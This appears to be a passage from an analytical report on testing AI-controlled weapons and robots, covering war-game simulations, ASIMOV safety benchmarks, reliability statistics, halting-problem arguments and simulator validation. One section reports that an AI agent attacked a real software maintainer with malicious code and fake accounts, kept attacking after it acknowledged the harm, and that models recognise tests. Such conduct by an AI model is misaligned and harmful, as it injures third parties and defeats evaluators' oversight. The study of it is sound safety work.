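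The first row makes civilian strikes look more common than they are. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and a single civilian strike among them is enough to count. LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 strikes are about 1.4 per cent of its choices. That is still alarming, because the list labelled the targets as hospitals and refugee camps, and no commander may lawfully order even one such attack.

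The average harm per strike can also mislead. A model that bombs one hospital scores 210. If it also bombs ten bridges, its score falls to about 24, although the expected casualties have risen from 210 to 260. Reporting the total harm for each simulation would avoid this problem.

The rise in harm over the 14 turns is probably the most useful result for testers. Drinkall contrasts this multi-turn design with work by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful orders and counted refusals. Tests like theirs, which give one order at a time, can't detect conduct that worsens during a conflict.

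### What the text leaves out

A weapon's controller rarely receives a target already labelled "hospital". The invented drone receives a blurred heat image and first has to detect the people in it. A text simulation leaves out that step, so it works best as a minimum test. It can show that a model is unfit to choose targets, for example if the model picks a refugee camp from a labelled list, but it can't show whether a model that passes would detect the person under the awning.

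The dual-use results are harder to interpret. Whether a strike on a bridge is lawful depends on details that Drinkall's scenarios don't include, and the measure counts every such strike equally. Drinkall calls these strikes a legal grey zone and doesn't treat them as violations.

Drinkall also acknowledges that the study has no human baseline, and that the list of options may have encouraged aggression because half of them were strikes. If officers played the same game and chose more civilian targets than Gemini-2.5 did, its 0.90 strikes would look better by comparison, though they would still be unlawful. The results also don't show how a model would behave after retraining for military use.

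### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, unlike DARPA's programme, concern robots that operate around people. The first, built by Sermanet and colleagues, tests what they call semantic safety, the common-sense precautions that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone allergic to them.

The researchers needed pictures of dangerous scenes but couldn't safely stage them. They started with ordinary frames from videos of robots and people doing chores. A model proposed a change to each frame, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made it. The first model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. "Grasp the chainsaw" may be sensible for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the table. Other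 questions came from hospital injury reports and from ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

The full collection has 2.9 million instructions. People labelled only part of the test set, which has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, and none of the training set.

The same process generated "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that go at the start of the model's instructions. With the best of these, a model's judgements matched people's 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Sermanet and colleagues also found a trade-off between short, general constitutions, which rely more on the model's own good tendencies, and long, detailed ones, which remained more effective when the model had been compromised.

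These results are from 2025 and involve older models. The same model also wrote both the scenes and the rules, so both omit any hazard it missed. Newer models don't remove this weakness, but Sermanet and colleagues partly addressed it by photographing some everyday scenes themselves.

ASIMOV-2.0 added video. According to its project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, its developers turned written accounts of injuries and lists of safety constraints into realistic images and clips in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. They then tested whether models noticed the risk and triggered an intervention. Some questions concern the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much it can lift. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, report that every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. Those models too are now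 out of date. (Eide and Holt's company proposes its own certification scheme for robots, so it has an interest in showing that tests of the model alone are inadequate.)

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests the model as a supervisor of other software. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tests are closer to what a tester of the invented drone would need, because a drone that can't tell whether a street is clear should ask a person. Google's launch posts gave no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and left them to a separate technical report.

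Google did publish ER 2's results on two other safety tests. According to Utomo, it scored 97.9 per cent on following safety instructions and 93.0 per cent on detecting people within a metre. Its predecessor, ER 1.6, scored 47.2 and 51.1 per cent on the same tests. Months earlier, Google had called ER 1.6 "our safest robotics model to date". That may be true despite these scores, because it only compares ER 1.6 with earlier models.

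Even a score of 93.0 per cent means seven errors in every 100 test cases. Google DeepMind says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its robots' ability to stop when people come near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars users from using the model for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

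A household benchmark would also need different correct answers to test weapons, because an instruction to fire a missile at a vehicle is always undesirable at home but may be lawful in war. A model that refused every attack would get a perfect score on the household benchmark, but that score would not show whether the model could tell a tank from an ambulance.

### Right answers and unsafe actions

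In many ASIMOV questions, a model is shown a scene and asked whether an instruction is undesirable. The wording already points to a possible hazard, whereas a robot at work is given a task and has to detect the hazard while doing it. If a tester asked the drone's model whether it may mark a tank with a person 80 metres away, the answer would probably be no. On a real mission, the same model might be on its fortieth vehicle, with orders to finish by dusk, and have to detect a person at the edge of one frame without being asked about people nearby.

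Researchers have measured this gap in simulated household robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, in which 450 of 750 tasks were hazardous and the robots refused only 5 to 10 per cent of the hazardous instructions. In another benchmark, AgentSafe, even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost no instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also concludes from AgentSafe that many systems detect a danger but don't plan safely in response. These results come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

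Refusal isn't always the right response either. In the 161 household scenarios of IS-Bench, the instructions are harmless and the danger develops during the task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that the robot then has to remove the hazard and finish the job, and that safeguards that only block unsafe actions leave the task undone. Prompting the models to reason about safety made them safer in IS-Bench, but they completed fewer tasks.

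### The July 2026 cybertesting incident

The clearest recent evidence of the gap comes from software agents. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a computer-security challenge with access to the live internet. It found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

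Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this case with a simulated internet. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation.

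After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every run Järviniemi and colleagues observed, even with all 16 additions. Those facts should have made an explicit prohibition unnecessary. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers note that such an order would normally appear in the operator's instructions, where it might have more effect.

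Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

They suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training data to check. They also found "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, even though human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found in the models' answers supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.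 Anthropic found similar bias in separate incidents of its own.

The programmer Simon Willison considers the incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. Those choices explain how the model could reach real targets, but not why it attacked someone it identified, when asked, as a real person.

Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their findings extend beyond computer security, but their method would be easy to adapt for a robot. A tester could pause the drone just before it marks a vehicle, add a report of a child nearby, and compare the model's answers with its actions.

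### When the model recognises the test

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Attempts | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
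| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might attack if the opportunity were easier. Opus 5.5's reasons are more reassuring, but the newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, were much more likely than Mythos 5 to write in their reasoning that the challenge might be a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising such tests.

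Suppose the drone's model recognises simulated footage 80 per cent of the time, and when it does, it never marks a vehicle near a civilian. Otherwise, it marks such vehicles 10 per cent of the time. Its failure rate would be 2 per cent in the simulator but 10 per cent in the field, where nothing looks simulated. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a language model can detect signs of a test without anyone having designed it to.

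Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes the civilians are simulated may take less care to avoid harming them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its figure of 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their replay of the July incident for this reason.

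They nevertheless advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when a model has correctly identified a simulation. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, so a model can also mistake reality for a simulation in the field, and if it controls a weapon, that mistake could kill someone.

Testers can't easily measure how often a model recognises a test. Only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct, but when the investigators asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified it as one. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Even so, a log that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

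A more direct check for the drone would be to compare the model's decisions in simulated scenes with its decisions on real recordings of similar scenes, staged with volunteers and no munition. If it holds back more often in simulation, the simulator's score overstates its restraint. This would work for a single decision about a parked tank, but would be much harder for a whole mission, because a recording can't change in response to what the drone does.

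## How much confidence a finite set of tests or proofs can give

A drone that wrongly marks one vehicle in 100 will get through 50 test vehicles without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time. So even if the drone behaves in the simulator exactly as it would in the field, a clean record doesn't show that it never fails. Testers can, however, use the record to calculate an upper limit on how often the drone might fail.

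### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the drone wrongly marks a fraction *p* of the vehicles it meets. A tester runs *n* independent tests and picks each kind of scene as often as the drone would meet it in use. (Engineers call that mix of situations the operational profile.) The chance that the drone passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean record would take remarkable luck, and testers usually draw the line at luck with a probability of 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record:

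p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 215 | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

The second row matches the number of configurations in the REBAR trial. A drone that made no errors in 215 independent runs could still mark as many as 14 in every 1,000 vehicles wrongly. A single error would raise that limit to 22.

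This is usually called a 95 per cent upper limit. It means that if the drone were above the limit, fewer than one batch of tests in 20 would be free of failures. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that this particular drone is below the limit.

Three million runs are practical in a simulator. If each run takes a minute, a thousand computers would finish in 50 hours. Judging the results may take much longer. If a person needs a minute to decide whether the harm in each run was excessive, judging all three million would take about 25 years of full-time work.

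### Repeated scenes and the wrong profile

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose a tester gets 3,000 clean runs by running 30 scenes 100 times each with tiny changes. If the drone handles all 100 versions of a scene alike, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the limit is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Using the same few pedestrian models in thousands of simulated streets causes a milder version of this problem.

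A wrong profile can do more damage. Suppose the drone passes 3,000 tests in the desert, where its true error rate is one in 10,000. The limit of 0.1 per cent is correct there. In the town it wrongly marks 7.5 vehicles in 100, 75 times the limit, and the calculation does not show this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out more generally that a program's reliability depends on its environment. They knew of no way to measure how stressful one environment is compared with another, so they could not use a result from the first to predict reliability in the second.

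Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to pick scenes that look dangerous, so those scenes aren't draws from the profile either. Passing 3,000 of them is encouraging, but the tester can't use 3,000 as the number of tests in the formula.

### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Engineers worked through these problems for aircraft decades ago. The usual requirement for a civil airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

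In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to show by testing that software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a tester running one copy would wait, on average, over a million years to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a decent estimate.

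They then examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate per input from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the airliner standard, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs are the slowest to find because they hardly ever cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

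Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester restarts the count of clean runs after every change.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If the failures were independent and each version failed once in a million executions, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, failures coincided far more often than independent failures would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every team.

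The same would apply to a drone with two recognition programs that must both report a clear street. If each program misses 30 civilians in 100 and their errors are independent, both would miss only 9 in 100. But if both miss the same 30 because those people are under awnings, the second program adds nothing.

Butler and Finelli did find that testing works for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. Software that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets the airliner standard. If it handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. They set such cases aside because flight controls don't work that way. A drone that decides about a few dozen vehicles per mission is closer to the favourable case, provided that the simulator is fast and trustworthy. Nobody yet requires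 such a drone to meet a standard of one error in a billion.

Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory, takes a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, but acknowledges that it can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

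### What testers believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a different calculation, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For somebody who starts with no idea at all, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and has no other evidence about it, can give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To give it an even chance of running a billion more, the observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure.

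Engineers have some idea of how likely a fault is before testing begins, because they have read the code, proved something about it or built similar systems. Suppose the drone's developers are 90 per cent sure that its decision code has no fault, and think that if there is one, it causes an error in one vehicle in 100. After 215 runs without an error, they can lower their doubt from 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If the suspected fault affects only one vehicle in 10,000, the same runs lower their doubt only to 9.8 per cent. The tests are good at ruling out faults that cause frequent errors, but confidence that there are no rarer faults has to come from other evidence.

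A proof could provide confidence, but it can contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if the proof is wrong, the real failure rate is unknown and could be tiny or enormous. Past successes with the same development method don't add much confidence either. By their formula, someone who starts with no prior knowledge and sees ten projects out of ten succeed should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12.

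### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

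The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. He calculated that the testing would take 14 years with 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Jones was answering a different question. A huge fleet can show that cars already on the road have been safe, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how anyone could show that the cars were safe before putting such a fleet on the road.

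Events since then support both of them. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million. The cars did have failures, but the company counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence, and it came mostly from carrying paying passengers rather than from testing before the service began. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars keep to city streets that the company has mapped in advance, so the evidence may not apply elsewhere.

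Waymo also needed fewer miles to detect a difference because it counted crashes with serious injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Someone testing a weapon could similarly count every mark within 100 metres of a civilian, whether or not anybody would have died.

Waymo's way of gathering evidence is harder to apply to weapons. If makers measure a weapon's failure rate in use, the failures they count are strikes on the wrong people, and each war is a new environment. Strigini concedes that even for cars, the assumption that neither the system nor the world changes is "normally wrong". He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under such generous assumptions will certainly fail without them.

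### Importance sampling

If failures are rare, most runs teach the tester nothing. Importance sampling gets round this by running the dangerous scenes far more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for the exaggeration. Call the real frequency of a scene p(x) and its frequency in the tests q(x). Each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs

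Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 has a person lying near it under an awning at dusk, and the drone marks half of those vehicles, so its failure rate from this cause is one in 20,000. A thousand random runs would probably contain no such scene. If the tester instead puts the scene in half of the 1,000 runs, about 250 runs will end in failure. The tester weights each failure by the scene's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Random testing would need nearly seven million runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

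The saving depends on knowing p(x). If people lie under awnings ten times as often as the tester thinks, the estimate is ten times too low. More runs will not correct it, so someone has to count how often people actually lie there.

The tester must also have guessed correctly which scenes cause errors. Suppose a second fault, involving children in roadside ditches, causes an error with one vehicle in 5,000. It is four times as common as the first, but the tester didn't think of it, so it can turn up only in the 500 ordinary runs. There is a 90 per cent chance that it won't. The report would then give a failure rate of one in 20,000 when the true rate is one in 4,000.

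An honest report would also give the zero-failure bound, 3/n, for the ordinary scenes. With 500 clean runs, that bound is 0.6 per cent, or 120 times the estimate for the awnings. Importance sampling is a very efficient way to measure faults that testers already suspect, but for other faults they still have only the 3/n bound. A search such as adaptive stress testing can help testers decide where to concentrate the runs, so the two methods work well together.

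### An enemy who looks for the weak spot

All these calculations average over situations. The overall failure rate is how often each kind of scene occurs multiplied by how often the drone fails in it, summed over all kinds of scene. An enemy, unlike the weather, can deliberately make the scenes in which the drone fails more common.

Once the enemy learns that the drone misses people under awnings at dusk, they can park their tanks beside awnings and move them at dusk, perhaps to shield the tanks or to have the drone kill civilians on camera. If every vehicle the drone meets is now in such a scene, its failure rate rises from one in 20,000 to one in two, although nobody has changed the drone. The earlier estimate was correct for the mix of scenes the drone met before the enemy changed tactics.

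A clean test record offers little protection against an enemy who can arrange the scene the drone faces. Ten factors with ten settings each produce ten billion scenes. Three million clean runs, drawn evenly from those scenes, show that the drone fails in fewer than about one in a million. It could still fail every time in 10,000 scenes, and the enemy only has to be able to arrange one of them.

To exploit a weakness in the weapon, an enemy has to find it, which may take a captured drone or many observed strikes, and some scenes are hard to stage. Testers can play the enemy and look for the worst scene instead of the average one. But there is no simple equivalent of the 3/n rule for a search that finds no failure, because the value of the search depends on how ingenious the testers are compared with the enemy. The mix of scenes the weapon meets also changes even when nobody is trying to exploit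 it. After the first few strikes, for example, people take shelter in places where they didn't before.

A proof about the decision code doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every sequence of beliefs, including one that an enemy engineered, though an enemy could and would still attack the sensors. This coverage is a reason to want proofs of everything, but some writers have argued that such proofs are mathematically impossible.

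### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, lead up to their argument with variations on the trolley problem. In the first few, either there is no right choice or it depends on whether a villain changes her mind or on a rusted switch that nobody knows about, so a human would do no better than a robot. The last variation has none of these obstacles.

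A robot guard must decide whether to release a villain who may have reformed. She is an engineer who has written software to control a railway switch, and she hands over the complete source code. The robot ought to release her and let her install the software if it never sends a trolley towards the workers on the closed track, whatever the input. Otherwise, it ought to keep her in custody. The code fully determines which choice is right, and nothing is hidden or random, but no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might have written.

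The proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the result that no program can answer this question in every case. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H outputs that it would stop, D loops forever. Otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it won't. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

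Englert and colleagues then show that a perfect robot guard would amount to H:

1. Take any program B and an input for it, and suppose somebody wants to know whether B stops.
2. Write switch software that contains B. When a signal *n* bits long arrives, the software runs B for *n* steps and no further.
3. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. If not, it sets the switch safely.

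Some signal makes this software dangerous if B eventually stops, and none does otherwise. A guard that always judged switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The software always finishes running, since each signal allows only a limited number of steps, but the guard can't check every signal because there is always a longer one.

In a military version of the problem, terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving convoys. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles, read the autopilot's code, and use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. No drone can analyze every convoy's code correctly.

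Englert and colleagues want a ban on autonomous weapons, and worry that a government whose weapon had killed the wrong people might use their theorem to excuse the deaths as a provably unavoidable exception.

### The drone that never reaches a decision

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a broader conclusion from the same mathematics. In the paper's example, a drone flying to destroy enemy aircraft at a base has learned three commitments from data: destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike, civilians gather at the base, apparently as human shields, and the drone must work out whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, it continues the strike by default.

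Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would establish in advance whether a drone will reach a decision. He argues that no such machine can give a guarantee, because of the halting problem. He concludes that machines that learn their principles from data can't be moral agents, since a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time. He leaves open whether the argument extends to machines with hand-written rules.

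The halting problem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but it doesn't show that a particular program can't be checked. A typical image-recognition network performs the same fixed number of calculations on every picture, so it always finishes, even if nobody can interpret its internal values. A language model could in principle keep writing, but engineers routinely cap the length of its answers. Learning from data does make a machine hard to understand, but that is a separate problem from whether it halts.

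The fatal default is also a design choice. An engineer can add a timer that aborts the strike if the drone hasn't confirmed it within two seconds. The drone then always confirms or aborts the strike in time, even if its calculation hasn't finished. The timer wouldn't make the decision a good one, but Passamonti's argument is about whether the drone will reach a decision at all.

He assumes that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue. But operators freeze, faint and lose their radio link, and nobody can guarantee in advance that one will answer in time. If the lack of such a guarantee disqualifies a drone from moral agency, it seems to disqualify the operator too. The halting problem is therefore not a good reason to deny that a drone is a moral agent, though there may be others.

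### Finite programs and the right to refuse

The argument about the switch is better, because Englert and colleagues claim less. They prove that no guard judges every possible program correctly, and add that the cases a guard gets wrong may be rare and artificial. It is hard to say whether they are rare, because "most programs" has no obvious meaning when there are infinitely many.

The proof needs signals of unlimited length. A real switch might accept at most 40 bits, which allows about 2.2 trillion different signals. At a million a second, a computer could try them all in under a month. Any real computer has a finite memory, so a model checker could in principle search all its states, as in the six-state version of the drone. But a thousand bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so in practice time limits engineers long before Turing's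 result does.

The guard in the story also has only two options, while a real reviewer could let the engineer go home and not install her software until she supplies a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but a computer can routinely check one. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to hand over a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. A reviewer who follows that rule and uses a sound checker will never accept software that breaks its specification. The only mistakes will be rejections of harmless software that nobody managed to prove harmless.

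That works for approving a weapon because rejecting one is safe. It doesn't work for the drone on the roof of the convoy. If the drone fires whenever it lacks a proof of innocence, it will kill passengers in ordinary cars, and if it holds its fire, some hijacked convoys will crash. An army that wants to avoid this choice has to act earlier, for instance by allowing only vehicles with approved software on the road.

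The theorem still rules out a checker that can take any weapon's software and always report correctly whether it obeys its rules. An authority therefore can't promise to evaluate whatever manufacturers send. It has to require designs that its methods can handle, with limited inputs, limited memory and loops that are sure to end. A government that approves any other design can hardly use the halting problem as an excuse later.

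Such limits have a drawback, because simpler designs usually do less, as Littlewood and Strigini note. They also note that designers tend to use the flexibility of software to add functions. A drone with a small decision program and a short list of permitted situations is easier to prove things about. But commanders will want to know why it turns back from many streets where a more elaborate drone might have managed well.

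## From the simulator to the battlefield

Three million simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit on how often the drone fails in that simulator. The limit applies to a real street only if the simulated street resembles it in every way that affects the drone. Engineers use the term "simulation-to-reality gap" for the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world.

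### Where a simulated street differs from a real one

Sensors cause much of the gap. A heat camera detects a person by the contrast between the body and its background. Suppose the drone's simulator gives every wall the temperature of the air. A person sitting against a wall at dusk then stands out clearly and scores 0.75, above the drone's threshold of 0.6, so the drone does not mark the tank beside them. A real wall that has stood in the sun all day is nearly as warm as skin. Against that wall the same person scores 0.55, the program stores "no civilian within 100 metres", the drone marks the tank, and the munition kills the person. The decision program applied its rules correctly both times, but in the real street it was working from a wrong detection.

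Differences between simulated and real images that people would hardly notice can affect how a robot performs. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, built simulated copies of real scenes from short videos and tested robot arms in both the real scenes and the copies. When they let a real arm move but fed its software simulated images, they found that the images caused most of the error. They suspect details such as slightly different lighting and missing shadows.

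Simulations can also differ from the battlefield in how people behave, because simulated people follow a script, while a real family may run towards a tank if the only cellar in the street is next to it.

Communications fail in ways that a simple simulator leaves out. Suppose the operator can send an order to withdraw a mark. The order arrives at once in the simulator, but in the town a block of flats cuts the radio link for eight seconds. The munition lands after six, before the order can get through.

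Timing differs too, because some simulators pause the world while the robot's software finishes a calculation. If recognition takes 1.5 seconds on the drone's overheated processor, a car doing 50 kilometres an hour moves 21 metres. A family that the drone places 115 metres from the target may be only 94 metres away when the drone acts. Clocks can also cause faults. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes how six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007.

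Simulated hardware also stays new unless someone programs it to wear out. If a hard landing bends the drone's camera mount by two degrees, the drone will misplace objects one kilometre away by 35 metres. Other machines on the battlefield can also change the conditions the drone faces. A friendly radar may interfere with its receivers, or another drone's strike a minute earlier may have filled the street with smoke and driven the residents into doorways.

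### Validating the simulator

Testers validate a simulator by running the same systems in simulation and in the real world, under conditions as similar as they can make them, and comparing the results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm on nine tabletop tasks. The researchers ran five vision-language-action models 11,800 times in simulation and 1,115 times on the real arm. They varied the look of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object the arm had to handle.

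The table shows how closely each simulator's ranking of the five models matched their ranking on the real robot. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Simulator | Look of the scene | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
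| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the real robot's exactly when the wording changed, but was no better than chance when the look of the scene changed. In the second case, the model that came first on the real robot came fourth in the simulator. So a simulator that is valid for one kind of question can be useless for another. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each model had only about 45 real trials for each kind of change. Its success rate could easily be off by seven percentage points, which is enough to swap two similar models. One swap between neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9.

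The simulators also differed on what makes robots fail. Unfamiliar objects caused the most failures on the real arm, but a changed layout caused the most in VLA-Arena, so an engineer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness.

REALM's average rose to 0.875 after the researchers briefly trained the models on demonstrations recorded in the simulator. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with none, probably because the models had adapted too closely to the simulator. Jain and colleagues also needed a short round of such training. Their scores measure how closely simulated and real results rise and fall together. After the training, these averaged 0.9 over six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. But this training changes the system under test, so a weapon's simulated score would come from a slightly different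 version than the one in the field, unless the maker fielded the adapted version too.

Even a simulator that ranks systems correctly can get their failure rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated copy of a robot's workspace ranked three control programs correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Yet in five of the six comparisons, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one.

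A simulator could as easily understate errors as overstate them. Suppose three drones wrongly mark 1, 2 and 3 vehicles in 100 in the simulator, and 10, 20 and 30 in a real town. The simulated and real error rates have a perfect correlation of 1, but the real rates are ten times higher. A buyer could use that simulator to choose the best of the three, but an authority deciding whether any of them should fly needs the real-world rates.

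### Proof, simulation and trials on one robot

If no single method is trustworthy alone, engineers can use several and investigate wherever the results differ. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) call this corroborative verification and validation in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. They tried it on BERT2, the humanoid torso that hands table legs to a person, and asked how often a handover succeeds when the person cooperates. They set thresholds of 95 per cent for a factory and 60 per cent for a research laboratory.

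| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | 87.8% |
| Trials with 10 volunteers | 88% | – |

The model checker's first result would have qualified the robot for factory work. The simulation contradicted that result because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, a failure the team had not thought to include in the formal model. But the simulator exaggerated the problem. In a check on the real robot, it lost its grip in 3 of 100 attempts, compared with 20 in the simulation.

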